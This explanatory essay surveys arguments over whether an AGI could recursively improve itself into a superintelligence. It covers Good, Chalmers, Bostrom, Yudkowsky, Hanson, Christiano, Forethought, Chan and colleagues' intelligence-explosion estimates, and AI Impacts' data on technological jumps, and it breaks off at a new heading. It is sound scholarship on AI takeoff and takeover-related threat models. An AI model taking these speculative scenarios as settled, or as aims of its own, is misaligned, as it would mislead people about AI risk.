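# Could an AGI improve itself into a superintelligence? The fast takeoff argument and its analogies

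## AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans, and a general superintelligence does so in practically every field. Many arguments about the dangers of AI go from AGI to superintelligence in a single step, in which the AGI improves itself or designs its successors and soon produces a system far more able than any person or organisation. That step could fail even if AGI arrives, so it needs a separate argument.

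Researchers use both "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI. One requires a system to match a typical worker in most professions, another to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do people's work at least as well as people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A lower bar for AGI also leaves a larger gap between it and superintelligence. AI abilities have grown unevenly, so an AGI whose weakest skills have only just reached human level would probably be well above that level in others. The gap to superintelligence would be widest in its weakest skills.

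Superintelligence is no better defined than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, used the term for a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects terms that writers have coined since 1965, including one from the philosopher David Chalmers for a superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, requires a system to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system could meet that requirement and still fall far short of Chalmers's.

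### Faster, more numerous, better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

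A system could have any one of these without the others. An ordinary person's mind running a thousand times faster would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours, but it still couldn't prove a theorem that the person could never have proved. Large companies have the collective advantage without the speed. One can design an airliner, which no single engineer could, but companies, governments and academic fields tend to move more slowly than the people in them. In the guide's example, one person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. A system with only the quality advantage might find ideas in physics that no physicist would have had, but think at a human pace and fill a whole data centre, so that its owner could run only one copy.

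Software is easy to copy, and Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that each copy of a machine mind would start with everything its predecessors knew. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. On that estimate, an AGI might come close to collective superintelligence through copying alone, without any improvement to the underlying system. It is less clear whether it would qualify, because under the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site, a collective must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Those systems presumably include existing companies and scientific communities, and millions of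 copies would outstrip them that far only on work that can be divided into parts.

Bostrom thought the three forms would end up equal, because any of them could eventually build the others. That may be right, but it assumes that enough research will produce whichever form is missing, and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it "could design even better machines". Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes that Good left the repetition implicit. One system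 designs a second, which designs a third, and each is better at designing machines than the last.

The machine in Good's 1965 passage already surpasses everyone at everything, so he was arguing that superintelligence would lead to more superintelligence. Good (1962) had addressed the step from human level in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a little more money. Once the machine had been schooled and had learned how it was built, its makers would have it design a bigger and much cheaper successor. Science would then advance explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling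 that kept its work uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Between them the two versions contain at least six claims:

1. An AGI can do AI research.
2. Its results make the next system a better AI researcher.
3. The gains continue, round after round.
4. They come quickly.
5. They cover all abilities, not only those useful for AI research.
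6. They reach far past human level.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. An AGI could develop models that are better at making videos or holding a conversation but no better at AI research. The newsletter Turing Post made a similar point about present systems in September 2026. A model that writes a useful training script has contributed to AI development, but showing that the contribution makes the next round of development more effective takes more evidence.

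Even if the AGI does produce a better researcher, the improvement may shrink with every round. If one round adds 20 per cent to a system's research ability, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, halving each time, the total gain never reaches 50 per cent, however many rounds there are. The definition of AGI doesn't rule this out. An argument that does needs something like what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

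Gains that continue may also be slow. Chan and colleagues report that a training run, the process that produces a new model, can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, ten improvements would take two and a half years, plus the time spent devising them.

The improvements may instead be quick and narrow. In mathematics and programming, a model can get immediate feedback on an attempt and learn from it. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and costly experiment. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general.

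Finally, quick progress across every field could stop short of superintelligence. An AI somewhat better than the best lawyer, chemist and engineer would not be a superintelligence. Ord notes that growth that starts out exponential often turns out to follow an S-curve, although the curve may flatten many orders of magnitude above where it began.

If any step in this chain fails, the argument from self-improvement fails too. That would not rule out superintelligence, because people could keep building better systems with the methods that produced the AGI.

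### What "improving itself" means for a present-day model

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers then add ordinary software that supplies instructions, stores memory and lets the model use tools and run code. A model set up to carry out tasks in this way is called an agent.

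In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) sort existing self-improvement experiments by what the system changes, whether its instructions, its stored memories and skills, its weights, or the surrounding code. They find that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds, and the more ambitious systems still depend on tests that people wrote. This is decent evidence that a model could not keep improving itself by introspection alone. It is less relevant to an AGI with full use of a laboratory, which could try out its ideas on real training runs and measure the results.

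Most of the present activity is in the laboratory. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do part of the work of building the next model by writing research code, generating and filtering pretraining data, and supplying the scores in reinforcement learning. People remain in charge of the rest. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its staff still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Chan and colleagues argue for watching software in particular because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

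### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in July 2026 that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the phrase for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Many writers mean something stronger. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, requires the feedback to be strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage gain per year keeps rising.

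Full automation and acceleration can each happen without the other. A laboratory that replaced each researcher with one AI of equal ability and speed would automate all its work without accelerating it. Another that kept its researchers and gave each a growing team of agents might speed up every year. Clark has used the phrase in both senses. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

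"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used it in 2008 to mean a running AI that rewrites the algorithm it is thinking with. A company full of AI researchers training next year's model is a different process, with slower and more visible steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same confusion, with one vocabulary covering everything from a model revising its own output to AI conducting AI research.

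The METR researchers gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They look instead for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The broad sense of recursive self-improvement is still useful for asking whether AGI leads to superintelligence, because it leaves the answer open. Ord uses the broad sense and explicitly includes cases where the gains fizzle out.

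### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. The simplest measure of its speed is calendar time. By that measure, a fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, and a gradual one lasts several years or more, with visible effects along the way. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes an extreme scenario that takes weeks or even hours. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff instead by how quickly world economic output doubles. He also contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm, a distinction that concerns continuity more than dates.

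The measures need not agree. Progress could be smooth and still take only six months. A superintelligence could also exist inside one company for some time before it affected any economic statistic. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power, though they caution that software spreads much faster. By their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

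"Intelligence explosion" usually means a self-feeding rise in AI ability that goes far past human level in a short time. Chan and colleagues define it by pace alone, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which could still end short of superintelligence. In some mathematical models, an explosion is growth to infinity in finite time. Ord, who analyses such models, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the usual belief is that the model stops matching reality before then.

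Views differ on whether an AGI would improve itself into a superintelligence. On the fast view, AGI would take over the work of improving AI and carry it far past human level in practically every field within days to about a year. On the gradual view, superintelligence would arrive through several years or more of accelerating progress, with large and visible effects along the way. On the third view, self-improvement would slow down or run into limits before it produced anything far beyond the best humans in practically every field, or it would stay confined to certain abilities.

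## The view that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence

Good made his argument in a few sentences and left most of its premises unstated. Chalmers (2010) wrote them out in *The Singularity*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which roughly corresponds to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence in his demanding sense. The argument runs:

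1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers supported the first premise partly by an analogy with evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. That premise needs no defense in an argument that starts from AGI.

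Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. His conclusion is therefore equally compatible with a gradual and a fast takeoff.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more faithful copy of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

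Recent history supports this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, recall that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. The best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that require reasoning, and by March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctorates. The premise could still fail if machine learning stopped working at about human level. This might happen because models learn so much from text written by people, who may struggle to demonstrate anything superhuman. That limit need not apply in mathematics and programming, where models also learn from their own attempts.

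The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chalmers labelled the first AI+ as AI₁, its creator as AI₀, and the gap in intelligence between them as δ. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. Each step relies on the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. If δ is a ratio and a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, up to the hundredfold point. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, reaching that point takes 49 generations.

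At three months each, roughly the length of a large training run today, 49 generations would take more than twelve years. Gains of 50 per cent would cut this to 12 generations and three years. If every generation doubled its predecessor's intelligence, seven would be enough, in under two years. Proportionality alone therefore implies steady growth but doesn't determine its speed. Chalmers derived the speed from the further assumption that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

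An older argument relies on hardware speed alone. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that computing speed doubles with every two years of its designers' subjective time. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers quotes this argument and adds that Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. One weakness is that a chip factory does not speed up just because the designers think faster.

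Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between people. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is decent evidence that small differences in ability can matter a lot. But Turing did not create designers better than himself, so the comparison doesn't show that the gains would continue from one generation of designers to the next.

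Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of "intelligence space", and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on them. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and teaching can't remove the limits set by the pupils' brains. AI designers can change the "brain" they are working on, so the parody does not refute the original argument, but it does show that the argument can't rely on its form alone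 and needs evidence about AI design in particular.

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would grow along with it if they correlate with it, or if better programmers are also better at building systems that have those abilities. In his example, a great designer of systems need not be happy, but it might be able to design a happy system. He regarded the strength of these correlations as an open question.

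Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+ or might stop others from building it, and AI+ systems might not want to create successors. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build AI+ first.

Chalmers's defeaters also include shortages of energy, money and other resources. He noted that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop because of such shortages, though he expected AI+ systems to find ways round them. With the condition "absent defeaters", he sets aside one of the main objections to a fast takeoff today, that AI research requires scarce computing power. Anyone using his argument to predict what will actually happen has to answer that objection separately.

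### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book deals with speed directly. As *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to the chapter, explains, he modelled improvement with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. At first people supply almost all the effort. As the system improves, it can do more of the work itself, until its own contribution exceeds everyone else's.

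Suppose that the system now supplies all the effort and that this effort is proportional to its intelligence, so that O = cI. In the simplest case recalcitrance is a constant, k. The equation becomes

dI/dt = (c/k) I

and the solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(ct/k). Every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes a year, so does the tenth, and the system is about a thousand times more intelligent after ten years. Whether that counts as fast depends entirely on c and k.

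Recalcitrance might instead fall as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent system finds improvements that its predecessors missed. If doubling intelligence halves recalcitrance, then R = k/I and

dI/dt = (c/k) I²

The solution is I = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t/k), which goes to infinity as t approaches k/(cI₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes nine months, the second takes four and a half and the third just over two. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months.

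One of the curves in Bostrom's book also reaches infinity at 18 months, though he didn't believe this could literally happen. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes his warning that the assumptions would break down near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. Bostrom called the equations "intended for illustration only" and treated a single number for intelligence as a simplification. Ord's analysis shows that, no matter how fast the rate of improvement, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, shrinks towards zero. Bostrom's equation leaves out this obstacle because it includes no training runs or other waiting periods.

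Much of the argument depends on whether recalcitrance falls. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Bostrom relied on past progress in hardware and software, which suggested a doubling every 18 months. If constant effort produces regular doublings, each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last, and recalcitrance must be falling in proportion. But Chan and colleagues point out that sustaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, among other fields, has taken substantially more researchers. Because effort grew, recalcitrance has fallen by less than Bostrom's inference implies.

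It is also doubtful that doubling a computer's performance doubles its intelligence. Chalmers noted the general problem in 2010 that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Growth that is exponential on the first scale would be linear on the logarithmic one.

Bostrom had two other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, or a system might start to have such insights in quick succession once it could reason well across many fields. Bostrom supported both possibilities with arguments rather than measurements, and Thorstad finds them implausible without more evidence.

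Bostrom's position was also broader than the fast view, because he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

### Returns from reinvested thinking

Recalcitrance covers a set of facts that nobody had measured. Yudkowsky (2013) had tried to identify them the year before in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that the main issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system can do after using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. If a month's work makes the system 10 per cent better, the dispute is over whether the next 10 per cent would take less time, perhaps three weeks, or more, perhaps three months.

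Yudkowsky agreed with an earlier observation that economists and others had proposed formulas for sudden accelerations in economic growth but had barely tried to model Good's idea. In an ordinary economy, workers get better tools and more knowledge but their brains stay the same, whereas in Good's argument the workers themselves become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its return-on-investment curves and state which curves past observations rule out. These observations include human evolution, improvements in computer chips and the progress of chess programs. The proposal was sensible because the claim that "intelligence improves intelligence" is compatible with almost any outcome until someone specifies by how much. But the paper mainly proposes this exercise and leaves many questions about returns open. Anyone who wants to argue for a fast takeoff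 still has to answer them.

Yudkowsky has also claimed that an AI could use the world's existing hardware and knowledge far better than people do. If it discovered a more efficient algorithm, it could immediately run that algorithm on existing computers. Bostrom gave a similar example about knowledge, in which a human-level system that reads extremely fast learns a great deal as soon as it gets access to the internet. Bostrom's example is outdated because models now read much of the internet in pretraining, long before they reach human level. An AGI would therefore have little left to learn this way. The claim about hardware has held up better, since training a leading model takes so much computing power that a developer who has just trained an AGI will probably be able to run a very large number of copies.

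### Very many automated researchers

Most defenders of the fast view now describe a process in which AI systems take over the work of researchers at AI companies. Very many copies work in parallel to train a better model, which then takes over from them, so no system has to rewrite its own code.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this version in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argued that even if hardware stopped improving on the day AI became able to fully automate AI research, software progress alone could still plausibly become faster and faster. They answered the objection that experiments and training runs take time by arguing that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so the researchers could keep speeding them up. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also work at Forethought,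 extend the claim beyond AI. They expect AI that can substitute for human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its more than 20 authors include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Chan works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that a University of Cambridge programme issued the paper and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper partly develops the Forethought argument and is not independent confirmation of it.

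Not all researchers find the argument convincing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. The split is hard to interpret, because the company researchers know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

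Chan and colleagues make a cautious claim. They think that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible, and they put no probability on it. The support differs a good deal from step to step:

| Step in the argument | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates most or all AI research | AI now completes research tasks that take experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023; some extrapolations reach months-long projects by mid-2028 | Measurement, then extrapolation |
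| Automation adds the equivalent of millions of researchers | One developer's computing power, divided by what an AI uses for a day's work | Measurement, plus an assumption about running costs |
| The added researchers outweigh diminishing returns | Past progress in three subfields of AI research | Measurement of human research, applied to AI through a simple model |
| Computing power for experiments suffices | Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments | Mixed evidence |
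| Training data keeps up | Models learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming | Measurement in some fields, argument in others |
| Hard-to-automate tasks do not hold up the rest | A theoretical model in which automation proceeds fast enough | Argument, with no data on which tasks these will be |
| Long training runs do not set the pace | Developers can improve a model after training it, and may learn to train faster | Argument, with no direct evidence |

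The estimate of millions of researchers comes from a short calculation. AI models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes today's running costs and uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers. Even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ only thousands.

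The automated workforce would also grow without new hardware. If a software improvement halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

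How much all these researchers would achieve is much less certain. Chan and colleagues argue from the opposite case, that if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but adding researchers may not help as much as removing them hurts. A company that lost nine researchers in ten would have to drop many of its best projects, while one that hired ten times as many would have to find new projects for them, and some of the new staff would duplicate each other's work.

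To estimate the effect of the feedback, Chan and colleagues borrow a model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β measures how much harder new improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better researchers. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Central estimates from past AI research put λ above β, but they are very uncertain. With these estimates, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's in about a year and a half.

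Most of this acceleration comes late. The calculation starts from today's pace, at which software improvements halve the computing power needed for training about every four and a half months. Each later halving takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. In the first year after full automation, training would become about 13 times as efficient, compared with about six times at today's pace. After about 19 months the formula reaches infinity, as in Bostrom's second case. Chan and colleagues accept that this part is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and computers can run only so fast.

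On these numbers alone, the first year looks more like a strong acceleration than a jump to superintelligence, but the calculation leaves out any immediate boost from replacing thousands of researchers with millions. If automation tripled the pace of progress on the first day, everything in the calculation would happen in a third of the time, and the steep part would arrive within about six months. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on the size of that first boost. Chan and colleagues report that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

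Even very fast software progress would have to translate into greater ability. The calculation measures the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, and no one has established how many times that requirement would have to halve to get from an AGI to a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to convert training efficiency into an effective number of researchers. They also expect the acceleration to end when AI progress meets computational and physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

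A defender of the fast view can use Chalmers's argument to explain how better AI researchers could lead to superiority in practically every field. The automated researchers do not need to be good at law or chemistry themselves, as long as they can design systems that are. They would still have to test those systems, and a year is not much time to do that in fields such as biology, where a test can mean a slow experiment.

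## The view that superintelligence would come gradually

Like proponents of a fast takeoff, people who hold the gradual view think superintelligence is possible and that AI will help build it. But they expect it to come from a very large number of improvements by many developers, with the rest of the world using most of them along the way. In arguments for a fast takeoff, one system, or one company's workforce of AI copies, usually pulls far ahead of everyone else.

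### Hanson on content and trade

The economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view in late 2008, in a blog debate with Yudkowsky over whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts and a transcript of a second debate in 2011.

Hanson thought that ability consists mostly of accumulated content and tools. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, has to reason well, but also needs formulas, software, data on materials and a record of which earlier designs failed. A better way of reasoning would not supply those. If Hanson was right, no single insight could make a system much better at everything.

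He also argued that no project gets far ahead by itself, because innovations leak and people trade them. If a project with 1 per cent of the world's AI researchers keeps to itself while everyone else shares their results, its researchers have to be 99 times as productive as the others just to keep up. The project could use outside results while hiding its own, but then its lead consists only of the discoveries it has kept secret.

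The argument about content has held up poorly. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading, as the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. Hanson also expected AI abilities to stay specific to particular fields. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that GPT-3, an early large language model, and several other systems had refuted this (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His claim is largely fair, because although models do need an enormous amount of content, a single training method lets them learn it for many fields at once.

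The argument about trade has a different weakness. It assumes that each project does only a small share of the world's research. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that one developer could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, so the first company to automate its research might suddenly be doing most of the world's. Its competitors would presumably follow once the method leaked, and its lead would then depend on how long they took and how much it achieved in the meantime. A six-month delay would matter little if AI improved slowly, but could be decisive if it improved as quickly as the fast view predicts. So we can't infer the speed of takeoff from leaks alone.

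### Christiano's argument and test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost the same effect on economic growth and military power, so the world would be changing very quickly by the time the most powerful systems arrived. This argument doesn't depend on what intelligence consists of.

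He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting an AI that slightly accelerates AI research to come first, then one that accelerates it significantly, and then one that accelerates it radically. He also argued that if it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits.

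Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling as well. For output to double in *n* years, it has to grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
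| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even the "slow" case is very fast by ordinary standards. Growth of 19 per cent a year, which doubles output in about four years, is nearly seven times the present rate. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, the world economy would be eight times its original size after seven years, and this path would still pass Christiano's test. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the same dispute, calls such a path "continuous, but fast", which is a better label than "slow".

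Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's argument for a software explosion, has modelled a gradual path. According to *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of his work, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The reviewer compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. AGI arrives roughly at the end of the three years, so most of the gradual part comes before AGI, and the step from AGI to superintelligence could still take less than a year.

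Christiano's prediction could also fail without any jump in ability, if a superintelligence appeared before the rest of the economy had adopted the weaker systems. We would learn more if the prediction came true than if it failed, because we would then know that weaker systems had transformed the economy first.

### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's argument assumes that AI will develop as most technologies have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) examined how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people to find cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. For each case they chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and estimated how fast it had been improving.

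They measured a jump by how many years early the new level arrived. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years of progress in 20 of them. But many of the earlier records were too patchy to show that anything unusual had happened. Only ten events, affecting 12 of the trends, both broke clearly with the past trend and brought at least a century of progress at once. Because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer guessed that a third of these would survive closer study, leaving 4 in 50, and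 thought that even this might be too high.

Large jumps are rare, but some happened for reasons that might apply to AI. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest regular liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. Once one could, the record for crossing the Atlantic suddenly reflected all those years of gradual improvement in speed. An AI could similarly improve at every part of AI research and still be unable to do the whole job until its weakest skill was good enough. Grace adds that people can sometimes predict this type of jump. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that missiles would cross the Atlantic far faster than planes as soon as they had the range.

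The result also depends on what researchers measure. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in destructive power per dollar. One critic, in a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, objects to choosing a measure that makes the jump disappear, because the bomb was important for being possible at all. A measure can also show a large jump that had little practical value. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but Grace recounts that it lost money for years and its owners never filled its holds.

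The AI trends in the study were smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate. Image recognition accuracy also shows no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a competition, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results for comparison. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has seen justifies thinking a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare. It still considers the question open.

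This is good evidence against a sudden leap to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could be a rapid change in the pace of progress without a leap. The study found several such changes. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a flight in 1956, and by 129 a year after it. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose about 14 times as fast after a discovery in 1987. None of the technologies in the study could do research on itself, so the study can't show how often that ability would produce a jump.

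### Whether weaker systems would matter

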